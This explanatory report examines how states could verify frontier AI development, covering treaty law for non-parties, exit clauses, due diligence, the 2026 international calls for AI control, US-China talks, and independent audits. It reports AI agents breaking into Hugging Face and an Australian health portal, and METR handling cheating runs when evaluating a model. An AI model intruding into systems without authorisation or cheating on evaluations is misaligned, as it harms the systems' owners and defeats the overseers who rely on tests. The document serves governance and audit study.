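# States that build frontier AI outside international agreements and independent audits, and what can be verified about them

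## What it means for a state to be outside the rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the projects that build them. No treaty in force obliges any state, including the United States and China, to open these projects to international inspectors. Outsiders can still test a model once its developer releases it, look for new data centres and power plants in satellite pictures, and follow the trade in AI chips. They can often use this evidence to estimate what a state's AI can do, but they cannot verify compliance when the state has no obligation to comply with.

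This limit also applies to arms control. No verification system can legally verify the compliance of a state that chose not to join the treaty, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), an arms control handbook by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre. Satellites pass over both parties and non-parties, but a non-party has no treaty obligations to check the images against.

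### The basic terms

Compute is the processing that AI chips do, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies. Training a model sets its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. Chips are much easier to track because they are physical objects. For that reason, *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's AI, centres its proposals on chips rather than data or algorithms.

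Monitoring means collecting information, whether by camera, seismic sensor or human inspector. Verification also includes analysing that information and judging whether a state is meeting its obligations. Enforcement is whatever others do when a state fails to meet them.

An independent audit is an examination of a model, developer or facility by a body that the developer does not control. It does not require a treaty, since a company can hire an auditor and a national law can require an audit. In those cases, the results go to the company or its own government, and foreign governments have no automatic right to see them.

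### Six steps from a duty to a response

According to the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (1995), a group of UN experts in 1990 divided verification into collecting information, analysing it and reaching a judgement. For a state outside a treaty, it helps to use a sequence that starts earlier and ends later: obligation, declaration, access, measurement, finding and response. For example, a hypothetical treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires its parties to declare every data centre with more than 5,000 AI chips. Country A has joined it and country B has not.

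The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for other treaties, defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it. A "third State" is one that is not a party. Under Article 34, in the text of the United Nations Treaty Series (1980), a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent, and under Article 35 the state must accept any duty expressly and in writing. So if a treaty bans training runs of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a run of that size breaches the treaty in a state that is a party, but not in a third state that hasn't accepted the ban.

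A state can have duties that don't come from a treaty. The 1995 experts widened the definition of verification to include Security Council decisions and promises that a state makes on its own and asks others to verify. Country B could promise to stay under 10²⁷ FLOP and invite inspectors, but it would still need to agree with somebody on how the checking works. Experts from 25 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, considered this for nuclear weapons in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023). Their working definition covers unilateral undertakings, but only "as set out in a verification arrangement". The promise also has to concern something inspectors can observe. Harack and colleagues leave aside agreements that are solely about beliefs or intentions, and a promise only to develop AI responsibly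 would give an inspector nothing to look for.

Suppose country A declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and inspectors count 26,000. The extra 6,000 are evidence of a false declaration, even if nobody knows what they were used for. If an analyst abroad estimates that a site in country B also has 26,000 chips, there is no declared figure to compare the estimate with. Similarly, a large data centre missing from A's declaration is a likely breach, while in B it is a site that other states did not know about. Some of the 2023 United Nations experts wanted nuclear verification to confirm that declarations are both correct and complete, which is impossible for a state that has declared nothing.

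Access depends on consent more for some methods than for others. The 1995 study calls data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections cooperative because the inspected state has to help. National technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, need no such help. A treaty can strengthen both kinds of method. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let any party request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspect site, anywhere under another party's jurisdiction or control. It also adopts a rule from the old treaty on missile defences that parties do not interfere with each other's national technical means. Country B has made no such promises, so it can turn inspectors away and put its data centres underground without violating any agreement. Arms control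 is normally reciprocal, with each state getting as much access to others as it grants them, so Country B has no claim to inspect Country A either.

Some rules can be verified without access to a state's facilities. The naval agreements of the early twentieth century did without inspectors because, as Harack and colleagues note, governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. AI is only partly similar, because a state can see roughly how much another invests in compute and electricity but cannot reliably see what computations it runs. Cyber attacks and spies reveal important information, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they can provide steady access to everything that happens in a rival's data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from signals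 such as power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead. An analyst could therefore work out the largest training run that B's 26,000 chips might finish in a year, but would not know whether anyone had run it.

Somebody then has to decide whether the state has complied. A treaty can settle who judges and by what standard, and it can give the suspected state a chance to explain. That chance matters because, as the 1995 experts pointed out, non-compliance can come from honest mistakes, and a willing state can clear up an odd reading by showing more than the treaty strictly requires. For country B, each government uses its own intelligence to draw its own conclusion about B's capabilities or plans. This also disadvantages B. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, one purpose of verification is to let law-abiding states demonstrate their compliance openly and continuously. Even if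 B keeps all its training runs small, it has no recognised way to prove it.

The last step is response, which requires that others learn of a violation early enough to act. The response window is the time between finding the violation and when it is too late to act. Harack and colleagues use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain why detection and punishment belong together. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by cheating a partner who cooperates.

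A small calculation shows how much speed matters. Let mutual cooperation pay each player 3 per round, mutual cheating 1, and cheating a cooperator 5. Let each player value a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. If cheating stays hidden for k rounds and mutual cheating follows for ever after, cooperation is the better choice only when

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

With δ = 0.9, a player who can hide for six rounds still does better to cooperate. At seven rounds cheating pays.

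Other states can also react to country B, by restricting exports to it or by matching its apparent restraint with their own. But B has never agreed with them on what counts as cheating or what should follow, so each government has to decide for itself when to act, and defend its action as policy rather than as a remedy for a breach.

Joining an agreement does not guarantee all six steps. The Biological Weapons Convention bans its parties from holding biological weapons but has no verification protocol, partly because, according to Harack and colleagues, the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Even all six steps have limits. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that verification cannot replace enforcement and does little to deter a state that does not mind getting caught.

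### Never joining, claiming an exemption, cheating and leaving

A state can be beyond the reach of a rule in four ways, and only cheating is unlawful by its nature.

| Position | Does the rule cover the AI project? | Is the conduct lawful? | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never joined | No | Yes | Their own satellites and intelligence, and whatever the state publishes |
| Joined, with an exempted programme | No, though it covers the state's other projects | Yes, within the terms of the exemption | Declarations and inspections for everything except the exempted part |
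| Joined and cheats | Yes | No | The treaty's full machinery, against a state with something to hide |
| Joined and left | Not once the exit takes effect | Yes, if the state followed the exit clause | Old declarations and inspection records, which go out of date |

No international agreement on inspecting frontier AI currently exists, so every state is in the position of a non-party. The other rows matter for any agreement governments might write.

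Exemptions for certain programmes, usually in defence or national security, seem clear in law but are difficult to apply in practice. Harack and colleagues expect verification in those fields to be dramatically harder than in civilian ones, because a check that proves compliance may also expose unrelated secrets. The boundary between exempt and covered programmes is also hard to enforce because model weights can be copied. A laboratory could train a model at a declared civilian site, within every limit, then pass a copy to an exempted military project for further training that inspectors cannot see.

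A state can breach a treaty without cheating, for example by miscounting its chips in good faith, but designers of verification systems also plan for deliberate cheating. Harack and colleagues borrow the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for an actor that follows the procedure only where others could catch it deviating.

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), governments' views of the risks and benefits of AI will probably shift faster than their views in other fields, so they will probably prefer agreements with a plausible way out. The paper also warns that an agreement that leaves states too little sovereignty makes violation more likely. An exit clause may therefore improve security by removing a reason to cheat, but it also reduces security by letting a state leave lawfully with whatever it learned and built as a party. Leaving does not make earlier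 breaches lawful, and a breach and a withdrawal can come close together. In the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a panel of government experts noted both non-compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and one state's announcement that it was withdrawing.

Strictly, "evasion" does not fit a state that stays out of an agreement, uses an exemption or leaves, because that state has no duty to evade. The 1995 United Nations study treats making arms control agreements as a sovereign right, and that right would not be worth much if states could not also decline to make them.

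The looser use of the word still makes sense, though, because a government can defeat the purpose of a rule while acting lawfully. It might stay out of an agreement so that it can keep developing AI while others hold back. It might also negotiate an exemption that covers its most advanced project, or give notice of withdrawal shortly before an inspection.

The looser use of "evasion" depends on motive, which outsiders mostly have to guess. UNIDIR and VERTIC give two reasons why effective verification puts some states off joining a treaty: they may not intend to honour it, or they may fear the intrusion. A refusal looks the same in both cases, so it is safer to reserve "evasion" for parties that hide what they had a duty to show.

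### Keeping an agreement and building safe AI

If country A passes every inspection, other states have good reason to believe that it ran no training above 10²⁷ FLOP, but they have learned very little about whether the models it did train are safe.

People often conflate these two questions, partly because compute thresholds exist for the sake of safety. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development on the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system will not cause serious harm), with international approval of each case. They found the understanding of AI safety too underdeveloped for this, so they used thresholds on pre-training compute (the compute used in the first, general stage of training) as a proxy. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so a model that stays under the threshold one year may be more dangerous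 than a model that exceeded it a few years before.

Testing the models themselves would address the question more directly. A state evaluating another's model has to be sure that it is testing the right model, that neither side's secrets leak, and that the tests measure what matters. Engineers may well solve the first two problems. Scher and Thiergart expected that even then, tests might be unable to measure many important properties, because the science of evaluation was still in its early stages when they wrote.

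Whether a state has joined a treaty does not determine how carefully it develops AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) believes that both the United States and China have experience worth sharing on AI safety and governance, although technical research on frontier safety is newer in China. It proposes that they exchange approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the discovery of novel pathogens, through government dialogue and unofficial talks. Either country can run such tests at home without a treaty, but other governments then have to take the results largely on trust.

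An agreement can narrow the gap if its drafters turn a safety goal into a claim that someone can check. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries might do this. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both will take further research and testing. With the right access, an inspector could confirm that a developer ran an agreed test before release and reported the true score. Whether a good score means the model is safe is an open scientific question, whichever country built the model.

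## What international law requires of states that build frontier AI

International law places few requirements on a state that builds frontier AI. A treaty could limit what the state trains or open its data centres to inspectors, but only if the state joins. General international law applies to all states, and under it governments are expected to stop activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries, but those countries have no right to inspect the activities.

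### How states join and leave treaties

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must carry it out in good faith. Under Article 34, it creates no obligations for other states unless they consent. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found no rule limiting how heavily a sovereign state may arm itself, apart from limits that the state has accepted. International law likewise sets no limits on a state's AI chips or training runs except those the state has accepted.

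China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but the US State Department regards many of its provisions as customary international law, which can bind states that have not joined the treaty. Customary law arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

An AI treaty could bind states that never joined it if its rules became customary international law, a possibility that Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties leaves open. But in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice looked for wide practice that included the states whose interests a rule specially affects. For a cap on training runs, those would chiefly be the United States and China, so a treaty that both had refused would be unlikely to become law for them. A state that objects openly and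 consistently while a custom is forming can also usually stay exempt from it.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has an exit clause with three months' notice, which North Korea invoked in 2003. Under Article 56, a party may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the departing state must then give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal did not appear possible without the agreement of all the other parties, and North Korea is still a party.

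The notice period for withdrawal matters for AI because a large training run takes months. Suppose a party to the imaginary treaty, which has a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, owns 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. If the state obeys the treaty until its notice runs out, as it is bound to, three months' notice gives the other parties a little over a year before the finished model exists, and twelve months' notice gives them about 21 months. With four times as many chips, the run would take only ten weeks, so a notice period chosen today may be too short in a few years.

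Article 70 preserves any legal claims from the state's time as a party, and under Article 43, leaving the treaty does not release the state from duties it also has under general law.

### What general law asks of every state

The general duty that matters most for AI is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm in other states. This is a duty of effort, so a government that regulates sensibly and acts on warnings does not breach it merely because harm occurs.

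The duty to prevent cross-border harm goes back to a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and imposed controls on the smelter. The International Court of Justice held more broadly in the 1949 Corfu Channel case that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. In 2010 it added, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that risks significant harm across a border. Its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change confirmed that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to all states, including those outside the climate treaties.

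By analogy, a government that hosts a frontier developer would have to know roughly what the developer is doing, require sensible precautions, and step in if it learned that one of the developer's systems was attacking computers abroad. Lawyers disagree about how far the analogy holds. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished draft articles on preventing cross-border harm. These cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences, which would include poisoning a river but probably not stealing a database. States also disagree about whether due diligence is binding law in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands say it is, but Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific duty of this kind.

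Even where the duty clearly applies, nobody has a right to inspect, as the Corfu Channel case shows. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The court held Albania liable for the explosions because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. But it also held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, and it rejected the argument that Britain could go in to collect evidence.

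The court did, however, allow a victim state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, because a state's exclusive control over its territory often prevents others from getting direct proof. A country harmed by a foreign AI system could build such a case from its own server logs and whatever the developer had published.

A state with a claim against another would then need a court that could hear it. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, and China has none in force. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm would also let a state withhold information vital to its national security or industrial secrets, which covers most of what an inspector would want to see in a frontier laboratory.

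### What the existing AI agreements cover

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States took part in negotiating this Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and signed it on the first day, as did Britain and the European Union. China did not take part. A state that signs must still ratify the convention to become a party. The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, provided at least three are by Council of Europe members. It did not have enough ratifications by mid-2025.

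The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

A less noticed exemption covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. This matters a lot for frontier AI, because developers work on their most capable models for months before release. The exemption does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore might not cover an exercise like the one reported by VOA, the American public broadcaster, in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An agent is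 an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction.

The convention has no inspectorate. Each party sets up its own domestic oversight and reports on its own performance to a conference of the parties. A party can leave with about three months' notice.

The European Union's AI Act has more force, but it is EU legislation and mainly regulates companies. An American or Chinese developer that sells a model in the EU has to follow the Act wherever its offices are, but the American and Chinese governments have no obligations to the EU under it. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that they serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private firm runs them. This exclusion covers French military AI projects as well as American ones. The Act also does not affect member states' powers over national security. The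 exclusion depends on how a system is used. If a developer sells a chatbot in Germany and builds a targeting system for a defence ministry on the same model, the Act covers only the chatbot. If the ministry later passes its system to the civilian police, the Act applies to that use.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity that July, both without a vote. Both concern only non-military AI, and resolutions of this kind are recommendations. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Dialogue is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026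 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The panel can publish conclusions but cannot demand a developer's records. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in an Indian newspaper, the panel described the Hugging Face break-in as exposing an "unravelling" of existing safeguards.

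Only the Security Council could impose a duty on a state that had refused every AI treaty, because all UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. The council discussed AI on 23 September 2026 at France's initiative. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) lists its permanent members as China, the United States, France, Britain and Russia. Each can veto a binding decision, so the council could not in practice impose inspections on China or the United States, the two leading AI powers, against their will.

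### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before that meeting, the President of Finland and the Prime Minister of Norway launched a short statement that goes further than any of these instruments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and signatures. The statement calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also says that governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and that UN member states should "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

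None of this is legally binding. The statement does not establish a UN agency, specify the thresholds or create a testing regime, and governments would have to negotiate all of that, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Public promises can sometimes bind a state under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Those statements were about France's own conduct, whereas the leaders behind the Call mostly say what companies and the UN's members should do, and none of them offers to open a data centre to inspection.

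The official list of 21 September has 22 signatures, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries are Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea are not on the list.

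France has not signed either. On 24 September, ChannelNews still counted it among the non-signatories and suggested that it might prefer to launch its own text. Around the same time, President Macron called for an international AI organisation, according to *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Although France is an EU member, the Commission's signature does not commit France.

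France's own text, the Paris Call, followed on 9 November. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), a Turkish report based on a Canadian government statement, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The developers commit to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), which also notes that the French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions. The signatories include American frontier developers, although the US government joined neither call. An outside evaluator may get further with these companies than with the United States.

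### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China were negotiating separately. On 25 September, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents, and Beijing confirmed both the next day. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. In both, the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up the channel. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text. The American text also uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, without adopting it.

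Neither passage sets out a duty to warn, a deadline or any means of checking. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, adds that the White House gave no starting date for the channel. Nobody has agreed what counts as an AI incident. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and argues that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

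The experts VOA interviewed have different ideas about what would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that enters a foreign database without breaking anything would therefore set off a warning under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. Triolo also points out that before the two governments could warn each other, both would need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents to them.

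The United States and China were still establishing the channel in November, according to remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would help each side test its own models better but would not let it test the other's.

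Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he also said that AI's harmful elements needed careful management. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in that account.

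On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December. There was little reason to expect global AI rules from that summit. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States was hollowing out the G20 agenda.

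### Why governments take these positions

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. A day later, White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios said the speed of progress was no reason to halt AI or to restrict it through new global governance structures. Both statements appear in reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek article that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

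There are serious arguments against a treaty capping frontier AI. A treaty takes years to negotiate and frontier AI changes within months, so the rules might be out of date before they took effect. The leading country would also lose the most under a cap, and if nobody could verify China's compliance, the United States might give up its lead for nothing. Meanwhile, the United States can deal with dangers through its own law, as it did in June 2026, when the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models and the company took them offline (KSAT, *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that month that Washington views AI's dangers "in a practical way", in terms of threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*,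 2026).

Nearly three dozen other countries signed an American-led declaration in June that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

The argument about China's compliance is partly circular, because the United States can't rely on a Chinese promise that nobody verifies but also opposes creating the kind of institution that might verify one. Foreigners also have to take American controls on trust. Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the June order a "strictly nationalist" reaction.

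Xi said in Washington that the United States and China, as the leading AI powers, have both the ability and the duty to keep the technology under human control, and he wants their rivalry to stay within limits, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. In July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. China also signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, according to tv3.lt's Lithuanian report *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. The argument for shared rules is that an accident in one country can harm all the others, so no country can make itself safe alone, and that countries have more reason to obey rules they all made than rules made by whoever is ahead.

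But China did not sign the Call for Control, which asks for something very similar. The Tribune suspects that Beijing is happy to claim the moral high ground "while conceding nothing on capability". A country that is behind also gains the most from rules that slow the leader. Xi's argument could still be right, but the way to test it would be for China to offer foreign inspectors access to one of its data centres. Neither China nor the United States has offered such access in any of these statements.

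The countries behind the Call mostly use AI that others build. They bear the risks of models whose development they have no say in, and an international institution would give them a say. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Canada's Mark Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability". Many analysts doubt such a body would have much effect without American and Chinese support, according to reporter.gr.

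AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the Call for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on as before. He would rather the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, including those against computer attacks, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. Enforcement would reach private developers sooner than a treaty could, but it would not affect a government's own AI project.

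Some of the absent governments want rules in a different form. Britain wants to develop safety standards through the G20, which it chairs in 2027. France wants to work through the United Nations and worries that a few will control the best models. Japan took part in the talks on the Paris Call, where its prime minister stressed technical cooperation and said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. India has consistently argued that governance must not make permanent the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it, and The Tribune thinks it stayed out of the Call to keep its options open.

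The companies have asked for more international coordination than their own government has. In June, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, that countries needed an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states could check whether others were keeping their commitments, and a system for notifying states of serious incidents.

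### The Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health data. The government learned of it in September. VOA lists the breach among recent incidents that show why governments want a warning channel. The breach is also a good test of what the existing rules require.

None of the instruments above clearly obliged anybody to tell Australia sooner. The Council of Europe convention contains no duty to warn a foreign government about an incident. The AI Act's incident reports go to European authorities. The US-China channel doesn't include Australia. The United States and Australia both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but Article 26 permits a government to pass on information without a request and doesn't require it to. Due diligence might help if the American government knew about the intrusion, or should have known. But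 a private company's actions don't normally count as the state's own, and Australia would have to show what American officials knew and when. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed the Call for Control, whose signatories ask for shared reporting of serious incidents, but it doesn't yet oblige anyone to report.

Such a duty could resemble the one states already have for nuclear accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States, China and Australia are all parties. The convention applies when an accident at a listed type of facility, including any nuclear reactor, releases or may release radioactive material that could cross a border and matter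 for another state's safety. The state responsible must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident, and follow up with information that helps others limit the damage. The duty also covers facilities that private companies run under the state's jurisdiction.

An AI treaty on the same pattern might require a government to send a warning within, say, 72 hours of learning that an AI system under its jurisdiction had entered computers in another country without permission. Australia would then have heard about the intrusion in June if OpenAI had noticed it at once and had been required to tell the US government. Both conditions are hard to meet. A reactor operator usually learns of an explosion quickly, and a licensing authority already supervises the plant,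 but a company that runs thousands of agents may find an intrusion only when somebody searches old logs.

The 1986 convention also makes notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, and it does not provide for inspectors. An AI version would probably make notification voluntary for accidents with military agents. If a state hides a nuclear accident, its neighbours may detect the fallout, as Sweden did. An agent that copies files from a foreign server may leave only a few log entries, and Australia, unlike Sweden, had to be told.

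## What independent audits check, and which projects they do not reach

Much of what outsiders know about what happens inside frontier AI developers comes from examiners to whom the developers gave access. Some test a model for a few weeks before its release. Since autumn 2026, a few have worked in the developers' offices.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a thorough audit as one in which the auditor uses deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. They wrote that such auditing did not yet exist in December 2025, although they counted a few recent reviews as early, limited examples.

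### How an audit works

The auditor and the developer first have to settle the scope. A company might sell a chatbot, keep a stronger model for its own researchers, and supply a government agency with another model that has fewer safeguards. If an auditor examined only the chatbot and correctly found it well controlled, readers could wrongly conclude that the company as a whole is too. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the entire company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. These audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

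The auditor then needs access. With "black-box" access, an auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, much as a customer does. "White-box" access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations, and "grey-box" access falls between the two. Training records show how the developer made the model, and compute records show what else it ran at the time. Interviews with staff can reveal whether they follow the written rules. In December 2025, most evaluators still had only the access that ordinary users have.

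Auditors run capability tests for dangerous skills, such as writing working attack code, and other tests for bad tendencies, such as deceiving the user. The results also depend on the auditor's judgement. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before its answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. If one auditor counts a cheating run as a failure and another leaves it out, they will publish different scores for the same model.

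Auditors also review security and procedures. They might check who can copy the weights, read the log of a release decision, and ask staff whether anyone overruled the safety team. These checks can matter more than the model tests, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

A good audit report states the audit's scope, the evidence, the conclusions and how much confidence they deserve. The company's board may get the full report, while the public gets a shortened version. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can.

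Audit findings go out of date quickly. A developer can change a model's behaviour in an afternoon by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review of the company's management once or twice a year, a new review after each major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily. The assessments they surveyed in 2025 were one-off.

### What different levels of access can show

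Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. Each level adds to the access of the one before.

| Assurance | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Several versions of a model through an interface, and some internal documents, for a few weeks or months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that only expert testers can draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
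| Moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews, for months | Carelessness; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Weights, training data, full compute accounts and any relevant employee, for years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
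| Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced visits, continuously | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

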